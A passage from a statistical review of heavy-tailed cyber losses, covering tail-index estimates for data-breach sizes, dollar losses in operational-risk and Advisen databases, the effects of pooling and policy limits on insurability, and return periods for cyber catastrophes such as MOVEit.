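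Among 374 universities and listed companies, the largest losses did grow with size, roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. This suggests an explanation for the estimated tail index of 0.7. Company sizes roughly follow a power law with an index of one. If an organisation with S employees can lose at most about S^1.3 records, only organisations with at least V^(1/1.3) employees can lose V records, and the share of organisations that large falls as V^(−0.77). If intruders take a few records about as often as they take nearly all of them, breach sizes have an index of about 0.77, close to the estimate.

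### A log-normal for the whole list

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list of 4,571 US breaches from 2005 to September 2015, of which 2,253 had a record count. They fitted more than 20 distributions to all 2,253, without setting a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected every distribution except the log-normal, which had a p-value of 0.21.

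Edwards and colleagues estimated the log-normal's parameters from the same data they tested it on, which made the test too lenient. Lilliefors's standard correction for this would lower the p-value to about 0.01. The log-normal is therefore the best of the candidates, but it does not fit the list exactly. Edwards and colleagues note that the data depart from the curve above a million records, the range that matters most for the mean.

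They also fitted separate curves to negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, and malicious ones, such as hacking. The log-normal for malicious breaches has a median of 3,141 records, and one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of about 27. Those parameters give the curve a local slope, or equivalent tail index, of 0.45 at 70,000 records, 0.66 at a million, 0.85 at ten million and 1.05 at 100 million.

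Hill's formula, applied to an unlimited sample from this log-normal, would give a tail index of about 0.57 above 70,000 records, although the mean is finite, at about 680,000 records. Edwards and colleagues make the same point when they describe Maillart and Sornette's power law as indistinguishable from the tail of their own curve. But half of the mean comes from breaches of more than about 150 million records, and the largest breach on their list exposed 130 million.

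### A maximum that did not last

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases and studied the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records that organisations in any country reported between January 2007 and April 2015. They first looked for a maximum size by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the breach sizes. A shape parameter of zero corresponds to a power law, and a negative one means that sizes have a maximum. For the 50 breaches above about 5.4 million records, the estimated shape was −0.61 with a standard error of 0.18, which puts the maximum at about 200 million records.

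They then fitted power laws that stop at a maximum.

| Study and model | Breaches in the fit | Threshold (records) | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette, power law | Not reported | 70,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 if 0.1 is a standard error |
| Edwards and colleagues, log-normal | 2,253 | None | No single value | Not applicable |
| Wheatley and colleagues, no maximum | 619 | 50,000 | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
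| The same, fixed maximum of 152 million | 619 | 50,000 | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| The same, growing maximum and changing index | 619 | 50,000 | 0.57 in 2007, 0.37 in 2015 | 0.47 to 0.67 for 2007 |

Every power law has a tail index below one, but the mean breach size is finite because the distributions have a maximum. The mean is 3.1 million records if the maximum is fixed, and about 6.3 million in 2015 if the maximum grows over time.

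The evidence for a maximum was strong at the time. With an index of 0.51 and no maximum, about nine of the 619 breaches should have exceeded 200 million records, but none did. Wheatley and colleagues expected the maximum to grow by half within five years, and warned that it might not hold because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion people.

Newly disclosed breaches disproved the maximum of 224 million records in less than two years. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) lists four breaches of more than a billion records that came to light between December 2016 and May 2017. The largest was Yahoo's, with 3 billion. Hackers had broken into Yahoo in 2013, so the maximum was already wrong for the period the study covered. With the 2015 index, raising the maximum from 224 million to 3 billion increases the mean from 6.3 million to about 32 million records.

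The log-normal did no better. Its published parameters imply that a malicious breach as large as Yahoo's had well under a 1% chance of happening within three years. The power law without a maximum predicted too many huge breaches up to 2015, but it also implied a breach of more than a billion records about every two years, which has been the better forecast since 2016.

A breach cannot expose more records than the organisation holds, so its size has a maximum. The maximum depends on the largest database in the world, which keeps growing as more people go online and a few companies hold more of their data. It could exceed the world's population, since one person can have several accounts.

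### Whether breaches have been getting larger

Edwards and colleagues let the median breach size change over time and found that a constant median fitted best, for both negligent and malicious breaches. A constant also fitted best for breaches above 500,000 records. They argue that heavy tails easily create the appearance of a trend. One industry report implied that exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. In simulations with no trend, an increase of that size occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

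Wheatley and colleagues instead let the tail index change, and found that it fell by 0.025 a year, with a standard error of 0.01. A tail can become heavier while the median stays the same, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other. But the evidence for the fall is modest, because allowing for it improves the fit by only slightly more than the penalty that Edwards and colleagues used to choose between models.

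Part of the fall in the estimated tail index may also reflect a changing mix of countries. Large breaches became more frequent outside the United States while the US rate was stable, and the foreign breaches averaged 4.2 million records, compared with 2.9 million for US ones. Averages of such data are unreliable, but a growing share of larger foreign breaches would look like a heavier tail.

In 2019, Wheatley and colleagues followed up with an analysis of 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from 2005 to September 2017. They found that attacks by outside hackers were becoming more frequent and larger. Across all types of breach, one in ten exceeded a million records, which is 100 times the threshold. For a pure power law, 100^(−α) = 0.1 gives a tail index of 0.5, almost the same as the 0.51 from the earlier data.

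### Missing breaches

The log-normal bends downward over the whole range of sizes, while the power laws are fitted only to breaches of at least 50,000 or 70,000 records. How much weight the bend deserves depends on whether the lists contain most of the smaller breaches. Maillart and Sornette thought they did not, because hackers had compromised millions of home computers, each of which could expose a few people's data, and almost none of these events appeared in the catalogue.

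If an index of 0.7 held down to 3,141 records, the list that Edwards and colleagues used would be missing about three quarters of the malicious breaches between 3,141 and 70,000 records. They cite informal surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported. Under-reporting could explain the whole bend below 70,000 records, but nobody has measured it well enough to confirm this.

Reporting laws also affect which breaches are on the lists. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 US states required organisations to disclose breaches, but their rules differed. Hospitals must report breaches of more than 500 records to the federal health department, so medical breaches may be overrepresented. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) uses state data that start at 500 affected residents in California and Washington and at 250 in Oregon, while Indiana, Montana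 and Maine include smaller breaches. Each state counts only its own residents, so a large national breach can look small in its records.

Almost 40% of the breaches in the data that Wheatley and colleagues assembled had no record count. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found about 300 such breaches a year from 2008 to 2011 and 1,110 in 2021. Leaving them out does not affect the tail if most are small, but the true tail is heavier than the fitted one if organisations tend to withhold the count when a breach is large.

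### From records to money

The tail index for the cost of breaches differs from the tail index for records, because a breach of a hundred million records does not cost a hundred times as much as a breach of one million. Suppose that the number of records has tail index α and that a breach of R records costs A·R^b. The cost exceeds x when R exceeds (x/A)^(1/b), and the probability of this falls as x^(−α/b), so the tail index for cost is α/b. When b is below one, cost has a lighter tail than records, and its mean is finite if b is smaller than α.

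*Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) divides the tail index for records by b, the exponent relating a breach's cost to the number of records exposed, to get the index for cost. It describes two published values of b. Jacobs estimated 0.76 in 2014 from survey data on the cost of breaches. With Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 for records, this gives an index of 0.92 for cost, so the mean cost is still infinite. But Jacobs's formula predicted $79 million for a breach of 1 million records that cost about $39 million, and $1.5 billion for one of 50 million records that cost $350 million. Farkas and colleagues therefore lowered b to 0.57, which raises the index for cost to 1.23 and makes the mean finite.

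| Tail index for records | Money, b = 0.76 | Money, b = 0.57 | Money, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Maillart and Sornette) | 0.92 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 0.51 (Wheatley and colleagues, no maximum) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| 0.37 (Wheatley and colleagues, 2015) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

Whether the mean cost is finite depends as much on b as on the tail of the records, and none of the three values of b is well established for large breaches. Jacobs's data covered breaches of up to 100,000 records, barely above the thresholds where the power laws start. The value of 0.57 comes from what *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* calls a "very rough" recalibration, and a line through the two large breaches alone would have almost the same slope. The value of 0.3, which Wheatley and colleagues cite from Romanosky, is based on larger breaches but compares companies with equal revenue. Larger companies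 tend to have larger breaches, so the exponent needed to convert records to costs is probably higher.

Breaches of the same size can also differ in cost by a factor of about five. According to ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, a regression of this kind explains only about half of the variation in cost. If the remaining variation has a light tail and does not depend on breach size, the tail index for cost remains α/b. If lawsuits or fines have a heavier tail, the index is lower. Estimates from dollar losses avoid converting records to dollars.

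The choice of b also strongly affects forecasts of total cost. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues multiplied a projected half a billion to a billion exposed records a year by an average of more than $200 each to get hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This assumes b = 1. In their 2019 paper, they estimated that extreme breaches cost $1 to $5 per record, which would reduce the total to between $0.5 billion and $5 billion.

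### Breaches since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for breaches from 2023 to 2026. In May 2019, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 8,754 breaches and 11.6 billion records. On 19 August 2026, its *Data Breaches* listed 39,116 breaches affecting 5.71 billion individuals. The number of breaches more than quadrupled while the total halved, so the two versions cannot measure the same thing.

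Privacy Rights Clearinghouse now builds its list of breaches from filings with 15 state attorneys general and the federal health department, so the list probably no longer includes huge breaches of email addresses or passwords that required no such filing. A tail index estimated from the new list could therefore differ from earlier estimates even if breaches had not changed.

Jia, Pan and Shan analysed 19,255 incidents from the Clearinghouse in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, using regression models, which do not estimate a tail index. They found that organisations took about 79 days longer to report breaches by insiders than by outsiders. Such delays would make the data for the most recent years incomplete in any new fit.

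## Money lost in cyber incidents at single organisations

Several studies estimate a tail index directly from recorded dollar losses. These losses come from data breaches, fraud, extortion, system failures and privacy lawsuits. Most of the estimates are below one, but they are based on the small share of incidents whose cost became public.

### Cyber losses in an operational-risk database

Banks use the term operational risk for losses from human error, fraud, failed procedures, faulty systems and outside events. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, searched a commercial database of such losses, SAS OpRisk, and found 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 losses between March 1971 and September 2009.

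Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, expanded the set to 1,579 incidents and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest losses, using the peaks-over-threshold method. A later work by Chen and Wang and the paper *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* both attribute tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses to this study and a follow-up. Neither gives a standard error. By the large-sample formula, a generalized Pareto fit with an index of 0.7 needs about 124 losses above the threshold, or about 8% of the 1,579 incidents, for its 95% interval to exclude one.

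Operational losses had already produced infinite-mean estimates before anyone separated out the cyber incidents. In 2004, Moscadelli analysed more than 40,000 losses that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had collected from banks, and estimated a tail index for each of eight business lines. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below one, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. If the index were exactly one in every line, two or more such results would occur by chance only about 2 to 6% of the time, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that the index is below one in some business lines, but they do not show that it is below one in most.

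*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used a later version of the SAS database with 2,123 cyber incidents since 2001. Cyber losses were smaller than other operational losses. Malicious cyber incidents had a median loss of $1.23 million and an average of $27 million, compared with $1.58 million and $41 million for other malicious losses, such as ordinary fraud.

### Losses in the Advisen database

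The other main source of data on dollar losses is Advisen, a US company that compiles cyber incidents from news reports, regulators and court records. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started from 132,126 Advisen events between 2008 and 2020. Only 3,792 of them, about 3%, had both a dollar loss and the company information needed for the analysis.

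They computed Hill estimates at many thresholds for each type of event and each industry sector. The typical estimate was below 0.5 in almost every group, and they concluded that cyber losses are "by and large" of the infinite-mean type.

The appendix by Malavasi and colleagues gives reason for caution. Of the seven distributions they fitted to the losses, the log-normal, which has a finite mean, had the best score on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (15,657, against 16,188 for the generalized Pareto distribution; lower is better). The many small losses largely determine this result, however, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected all seven distributions. For malicious data breaches alone, the test rejected the generalized Pareto but not the log-normal (p = 0.92), which would pass even after a correction for having estimated its parameters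 from the same data.

The quartiles that Eling and colleagues published for 2,476 malicious incidents in Advisen also look log-normal. A quarter of the losses were below about $20,000, half below $150,000 and three quarters below $1.11 million. The median is about 7.5 times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is 7.4 times the median, so the middle of the distribution is almost symmetrical on a log scale. A log-normal with this median and upper quartile has a finite mean of about $12 million, while the actual losses averaged $17.8 million. The table shows what Hill's formula would give for an unlimited sample from that log-normal.

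| Threshold | Share of losses above it | Hill's tail index |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 (the median) | 50% | 0.42 |
| $1 million | 26% | 0.56 |
| $10 million | 8% | 0.75 |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 0.95 |

As with epidemics and data breaches, a log-normal with a finite mean can produce Hill estimates well below one. Here they fall below 0.5 when at least half of the data lie above the threshold, so estimates with such low thresholds are weak evidence for an infinite mean. But the quartiles do not show that the losses are log-normal, because they contain no information about losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

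Low thresholds also affect Malavasi and colleagues' second method, a generalized Pareto regression in which the tail index depends on the year and the company's size, sector and location. For each type of event, they chose the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution. In most categories this kept nearly all the losses, including 109 of the 110 cases of cyber extortion, whose median loss was only about $10,000.

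### How the estimator changes the index

Eling and colleagues compared Hill's formula with a rank-size regression, which numbers the losses from the largest down and fits a straight line to the logarithm of (rank − 1/2) against the logarithm of the loss. The tail index is the slope with its sign reversed. Subtracting 1/2 from the rank corrects a bias in small samples. For the five example losses of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 100, the regression gives 0.54 and Hill's formula gives 0.45.

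In simulations, Hill's formula with automatic rules for choosing the threshold gave estimates that were too low, and the regression greatly reduced this bias. The regression also gave higher estimates on the real data, but most were still below one. These estimates are better evidence for an infinite mean than the Hill estimates from Advisen, although the regression assumes a power law too.

The choice of threshold can affect the tail index more than the choice of estimator. In Advisen, two rules for choosing the threshold gave tail indices of 0.84 and 1.29 for the number of accounts affected by malicious incidents, and only the first implies an infinite mean. For negligent incidents, such as accidental disclosures, the same rules gave 0.62 and 0.88. Dollar losses generally had a lighter tail than the number of accounts, and the two rules that Eling and colleagues preferred gave reasonably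 similar results for dollar losses.

The evidence on trends in the tail index is less clear. Eling and colleagues write in their introduction that the index is falling for malicious incidents and stable or rising for negligent ones. But their results for dollar losses show nearly the opposite, with the malicious index slightly higher after the most likely date of change and the negligent index tending to decline. They found no strong evidence that the overall distribution of malicious losses had shifted towards larger amounts.

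Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, examined how much the estimated tail index for Advisen losses changes when the analyst uses a different estimator or gives less weight to doubtful data. They point out that reported losses may be rounded, only partly settled, or so large that it is questionable whether they were ever paid. They report that a single $5 billion loss made up about 62% of total losses from 668 incidents in the information sector, and a single $4 billion loss made up about 53% of the total in professional services.

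Deleting such losses and applying Hill's formula to the rest would bias the index upward, because the formula would treat the remaining losses as the complete tail. Trimmed estimators correct for this. A common version keeps each doubtful loss in the sum but gives it the value of the largest trusted loss, then divides by the number of trusted losses:

α̂ = (k − m) / [sum of the k log-ratios, with the m largest losses set equal to the next largest]

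For the five example losses, deleting the 100 gives an index of 0.63. Trimming it by this formula gives 0.43, because the formula still counts the 100 as a loss of at least 20.

If the tail is a pure power law, trimmed and untrimmed estimates should agree apart from sampling error. Peters and colleagues found that their estimates varied greatly with the method and the amount of trimming, which suggests that the largest recorded losses do not follow the same curve as the rest. In their insurance calculations, the choice of method could change the premium from affordable to prohibitively expensive.

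### Complaints to the French Gendarmerie

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the mean in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*. They analysed more than 200,000 cybercrime complaints that individuals and companies had filed with the Gendarmerie Nationale, a French police force that covers 95% of the country's territory, mostly rural and suburban areas, and 55% of its population.

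Dacorogna and colleagues fitted one model to the whole range of losses, with a generalized Pareto distribution for the largest. An algorithm chooses the threshold where the tail begins, so the analyst does not have to read it off a plot. The fitted model had a finite mean, which implies a tail index above one. They describe a finite expected loss as necessary for insurability.

The two results can both be right because the victims are different. Advisen includes multinational companies that can lose billions, while the Gendarmerie's complaints come from private individuals and mainly small and medium-sized businesses, most of whom have limited savings or revenue to lose. A tail index from either dataset is therefore of little use for estimating the risk to the kind of victims in the other.

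### Which losses are on record

Advisen has the opposite bias, since it mostly records losses that became public. Of the 111,253 incidents that Eling and colleagues took from it, only 5,789 had a known dollar loss. The share was 7.5% for privacy violations, 4.6% for malicious incidents and 2% for negligent ones. Privacy violations often lead to lawsuits or fines, which produce public figures, and they account for almost half of the known losses. Most involve companies contacting consumers without permission, in breach of US laws on telephone marketing and debt collection. Many "cyber loss" estimates include the resulting settlements, though few people would consider an unwanted sales call a cyberattack.

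The $5 billion loss in the information sector also seems to be a privacy case, probably the penalty that Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The average and standard deviation that Malavasi and colleagues report for unauthorised data collection imply a loss of about that size, which would be around 80% of the category's total.

The effect of selection on the tail index depends on how selection varies with loss size. SAS OpRisk includes only losses above $100,000, but a fixed minimum does not change the index of a power law above it. The index does change if larger losses are more likely to become public at every size. If the probability of recording a loss is proportional to the loss raised to the power c, the recorded losses have an index of α − c, where α is the true index. With α = 1.1 and c = 0.4, the recorded index is 0.7, so the mean appears infinite although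 it is finite. A loss ten times as large is then 2.5 times as likely to be recorded. That seems plausible for commercial databases, although the pattern cannot continue indefinitely because a probability cannot exceed one.

*Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* notes that public operational-risk databases are especially incomplete for small events and for small and medium-sized companies. Eling and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing incidents in the six months before and after US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. If companies had previously hidden small incidents, the incidents recorded after the laws took effect should have been smaller than those recorded before. Most of the tests found no significant change.

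This is only mildly reassuring. The laws require companies to disclose that a breach happened, not what it cost, and few of the incidents had a dollar loss. Eling and colleagues included states with as few as ten incidents in each period, too few to detect a moderate change. Two of their tests also compare averages, which are unreliable for distributions with such heavy tails.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, but an insurer pays no more than the policy limit, so a $500 million loss under a $50 million limit appears in its records as $50 million. Fitting those payments directly would make the tail look too light. The trimmed formula solves this if the insurer knows which claims reached the limit and so give only a minimum for the loss.

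### Pooling when the mean is infinite

Pooling independent Pareto losses backfires when their tail index is one or less, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that n companies each face an independent loss from the same Pareto distribution, with a threshold of 1, and agree to share the total equally. Each company then pays the average. The average exceeds a large amount x if the total exceeds nx. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this nearly always happens because one loss exceeds nx by itself, so the probability is roughly

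n · (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) · x^(−α)

Without the pool, a company's loss exceeds x with probability x^(−α). Pooling multiplies the probability of a large payment by n^(1−α), where n is the number of companies. With ten companies, pooling cuts that probability to about a third if α = 1.5 and about doubles it if α = 0.7. With a hundred companies, it cuts the probability to a tenth if α = 1.5 and quadruples it if α = 0.7.

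At α = 1 the factor is one, but an exact calculation shows that pooling still does slight harm. For two independent losses with an index of one, the probability that their average exceeds x is

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of one and are measured in multiples of the minimum loss, or threshold. A single loss then exceeds x with probability 1/x. If two organisations with independent losses split the total equally, each pays more than x with probability 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²), which is higher than 1/x for every x above 1. The probability of paying more than ten times the threshold rises from 10% to about 11.5%.

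A theorem in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, by Yuyu Chen, Paul Embrechts and Ruodu Wang, extends this to every size of payment, any number of losses and any unequal split. It covers super-Pareto distributions, a class that contains all Pareto distributions with an index of one or less and some generalized Pareto distributions. The losses may be independent or negatively related in a certain sense. The theorem cannot hold when the mean is finite, because a pooled loss then has the same mean as a single loss and so cannot be more likely to exceed every size.

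In the paper's model of a market, companies that each start with one such infinite-mean loss gain nothing from sharing and at most swap whole losses. They may still benefit from passing losses to outsiders who have none and tolerate risk better. When losses have a finite mean, the companies prefer to share them.

### Policy limits

Insurers can reply that they never sell unlimited cover. A policy limit caps every payout, so the expected payout is finite whatever the tail index of the underlying losses.

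A limit on each policy does not remove the pooling penalty from a small pool. If n policies each have a limit L, the limit does not change the chance that the average payout exceeds any amount below L/n, because one payout at the limit is enough to push the average past that amount. For ten policies with a limit of $100 million each, pooling still raises the chance that the average payout exceeds any given amount between the threshold and $10 million. For a thousand policies, this is true only up to $100,000. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* similarly finds that diversification can remain undesirable when losses have a high enough maximum.

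Limits make an insurer's average payout predictable in a large pool of claims. The table is for independent Pareto losses, with the limit and the payout in multiples of the threshold. The last two columns give the number of claims an insurer needs for the standard deviation of the average payout to fall to 10% of its expected value.

| Policy limit | Expected payout, α = 0.7 | Expected payout, α = 1.5 | Claims needed, α = 0.7 | Claims needed, α = 1.5 |
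|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 62 | 72 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 410 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 24.1 | 2.9 | 2,000 | 1,330 |
| None | Infinite | 3.0 | Pooling fails | No such number, as the variance is infinite |

With a limit of 100, an insurer needs only slightly more claims at a tail index of 0.7 than at 1.5. The insurers' reply is therefore largely correct for independent claims, and insurance with a limit does not require a finite expected loss.

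The index still has a large effect on the price. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 increases the expected payout by about 5% at an index of 1.5 but more than doubles it at 0.7. With a limit of 1,000, the expected payout is 62 at an index of 0.5 and 11 at 0.9, a nearly sixfold difference within the range of published estimates. An insurer that does not know the index could easily set a premium several times too low or too high.

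Policy limits also leave the largest losses with the customer. At an index of 0.7, about 4% of losses exceed a limit of 100, compared with 0.1% at 1.5. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. They attribute the small market partly to heavy tails and partly to delayed information. In the Advisen database, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before the incident was entered.

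Malavasi and colleagues calculated premiums for a US financial company with $1 billion of capital and a $100 million limit per loss. Premiums were low for unauthorised contact with consumers, where the fitted index was above one. For malicious data breaches, where the index was below one, the insurer would need more than e^20 (about 485 million) times the company's capital. They concluded that an infinite mean compromises insurability.

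The limit makes the expected payout finite, so that conclusion does not follow directly. In the model, a very wealthy insurer is almost indifferent to risk and accepts nearly any premium above the expected payout. If the insurer needs 485 million times its customer's capital, the highest premium the customer would pay must be barely above the expected payout. The customer probably won't pay more because $100 million does little for a company whose loss exceeds its capital. A higher limit might make the policy worth more to the company, but it would also cost the insurer more.

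Their result for cyber extortion is more fragile. The fitted index rose above one during the period, and the insurer's required wealth fell from about 1,100 times the company's capital to a fraction of it within three years. Those figures depend on a tail index that changes with time, estimated from 109 losses, but the model comparison in their appendix favoured a constant index. In a later paper, *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024), Malavasi, Peters and colleagues found that dividing incidents into types often predicted the size of future losses no better than dividing them at random. They advise insurers to use the types only to predict how often incidents occur.

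All the calculations in the table assume that claims are independent, but one piece of malicious software can cause claims from thousands of customers at once. The insurer's total loss can then be unmanageable even with a limit on each policy, and adding policies exposed to the same software increases that loss.

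## Cyber events that hit many organisations at once

Insurers call an event a catastrophe if it causes losses for many policyholders at once, even if the total is modest. Cyber catastrophes are rare. *Rewriting History*, by the reinsurance broker Tom Johansmeyer (2026), counts 24 since 1998 that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, excluding attacks on a single company. Only six of them happened in the last ten years.

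The 24 events cost about $356 billion in total, and those from 1998 to 2004 caused 82% of the losses. Two computer worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for $73 billion each. The figures are rough. Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles ranking the worst viruses in history. For the biggest worms he relied on the security firm mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998 he had only a range of $250 million to "several billions", and he chose $1 billion, which he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

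Hill's formula, applied to his 24 losses with a threshold of $800 million, gives a tail index of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10. Halving every loss estimate from before 2005, in case mi2g and others exaggerated, raises the index only to 0.59. But the index rises with the threshold, to 0.61 for the 18 events of at least $2 billion and 1.03 for the ten above $10 billion. The six events of the last decade give 0.92 with a standard error of 0.37, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

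### Sorting insurance claims into shared events

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to get around this shortage by studying "cyber kittens", smaller events that hit at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion. They assume that kittens and catastrophes follow the same distribution, so they can use many small events to estimate how often a very large one should occur.

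The event data come from cyber insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. Google's Gemini language model used each claim's description to label it as a one-off loss or part of a shared event, and named the shared events. A second pass and a manual review merged different names for the same event. This produced more than 150 events, covering over 5,000 claims.

Henderson and colleagues checked 300 of the claims assigned to shared events and found four errors. Two of the claims belonged to a different event and two were one-off losses. They also checked 300 claims labelled as one-off and found none that belonged to a shared event. The labels therefore seem to match the descriptions well, but the check would miss any shared cause that was left out of a description.

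They could not measure the events in dollars, because claims show only the part of a loss between the deductible and the policy limit, and many claims were still open. Instead, they counted the organisations that filed a claim for each event, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. This corrects for differences in how many claims the data cover each year, but it also inflates the size of events from years when fewer incidents occurred.

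### The fitted exponent

The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure gave a density exponent of 1.74 for the weighted victim counts, so the tail index is 0.74. The fit passed the simulation test with a p-value of 0.524. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled copies of the data, the p-value averaged 0.41.

Henderson and colleagues also compared the power law with a log-normal and with a power law that has an exponential cut-off, both of which have finite means. The normalised log-likelihood ratios averaged −0.64 for the log-normal and −0.34 for the cut-off, which slightly favours the alternatives, but neither result was significant. The cut-off version includes the pure power law as a special case and can never fit worse, so its small advantage means little. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

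According to the abstract, each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times less probable. Probability here means the chance of an event at least that large. The results section derives a factor of 5.5 (10^0.74) from the slope of the exceedance curve. The equation there prints 10^−1.74, which would be a 55-fold drop, but the result given beside it, 0.183, matches 10^−0.74. A factor of five to seven corresponds to a tail index of 0.70 to 0.85.

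### An event every 206 years

The largest event in the claims was the 2023 theft of data from organisations that used the file-transfer software MOVEit. For each resampled copy of the claims, Henderson and colleagues calculated how often an event a given multiple of that size should occur, and averaged the results. The last column of the table instead applies the tail index of 0.74 directly to their estimate that an event as large as MOVEit occurs every 4.2 years.

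| Size relative to MOVEit | Published average return period (years) | Standard deviation | Return period at an index of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 23 |
| 100 | 205.9 | 621.0 | 127 |
| 250 | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 697 |

The published return period of 206 years implies a tail index of about 0.81 if an event like MOVEit happens once in five years, as it did in the data, and about 0.85 if it happens every 4.2 years. Both are higher than the fitted 0.74 because a few copies with light tails have very long return periods, which raise the average.

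Averaging return periods makes large events look rarer than the copies imply. Suppose one copy gives a return period of 10 years and another gives 400, for an average of 205 years. An insurer needs the average yearly probability instead. The two copies give yearly probabilities of 10% and 0.25%, which average about 5%, or one event every 20 years.

The 906-year return period for 1,000 times MOVEit also looks too short. In an average over power laws, the copies with the lightest tails matter more as the size grows, so the return period has to grow at least as steeply from 250 to 1,000 times as from 100 to 250. The return period at 1,000 times would then be at least 1,670 years.

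Henderson and colleagues give no standard error for the exponent. If the return periods are roughly log-normal across the copies, their scatter implies a standard error of about 0.2 for the tail index. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.35 to 1.13. The mean is probably infinite, but the claims do not establish this.

### From victims to dollars

The forecast assumes that an event with a hundred times as many victims as MOVEit would cost a hundred times as much. As a check, Henderson and colleagues looked up the four catastrophes from 2020 to 2024 on Johansmeyer's list and found that all four were among the ten events with the most weighted victims. MOVEit came first, followed by the attack on the US medical-payments company Change Healthcare and the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. The attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, was seventh.

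Victim counts are therefore a reasonable way to pick out events above $1 billion. Among the top three, though, Johansmeyer's cost estimates run in the opposite order to the victim counts, at $1 billion for MOVEit, $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare and $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike. His sources' estimates for MOVEit range from $1 billion to $15.8 billion, so the starting point of the extrapolation is also uncertain.

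If the cost of an event grows as the number of victims to the power b, the tail index for cost is 0.74/b, by the same conversion as for breached records. The mean cost is then finite if b is below 0.74. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, which suggests that b may be below one.

Losses at single organisations suggest the opposite. If their tail index is 0.6 to 0.7, as Eling and Wirfs estimated, the total loss for n independent victims typically grows as n to a power between 1/0.7 and 1/0.6. That puts b between 1.4 and 1.7, and the tail index for the cost of shared events between 0.44 and 0.52. Johansmeyer's list gives a similar figure of 0.50, but the list is too rough for this to be strong evidence.

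The number of policyholders also limits how many victims an event can have in the claims. An event with a hundred times as many victims as MOVEit could appear only if MOVEit had hit fewer than 1% of policyholders. Henderson and colleagues do not name the source of the claims or say how many organisations it covers. The claims also exclude organisations without cyber insurance, which may be hit by different events.

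### Five years of claims and 28 years of history

From 2020 to 2024 there was one event the size of MOVEit and none much larger, so estimates for larger events come from the fitted curve. An error of 0.1 in the tail index changes the estimated return period of an event a hundred times the size of MOVEit by a factor of 1.6.

Johansmeyer's list provides a partial test of the published average of 27.8 years, which implies about one event ten times the size of MOVEit between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues value MOVEit at $2 billion in their forecast, so the threshold is $20 billion, and the list has five events above it. If the true expected number were one, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

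They noticed a similar mismatch and pointed out that most of the losses date from before 2005. All five events above $20 billion happened between 2000 and 2004. Their curve implies about 0.8 such events since then, so the fact that none occurred is consistent with it. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, published in The Loop, Johansmeyer suggests that catastrophes are becoming smaller but perhaps more frequent.

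Either the early estimates were exaggerated or the risk changed greatly within a decade. If it changed, a curve fitted to five recent years is a weak basis for predicting the next two hundred, particularly if AI alters how attacks spread.

### Insurable losses and an infinite mean

If MOVEit cost $2 billion, an event a hundred times as large would cost $200 billion. The abstract gives a range of $100 billion to $250 billion and describes such a loss as "catastrophic, but not extraordinary relative to other insurance lines". Henderson and colleagues note that five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than $100 billion each, and two of those cost more than $200 billion.

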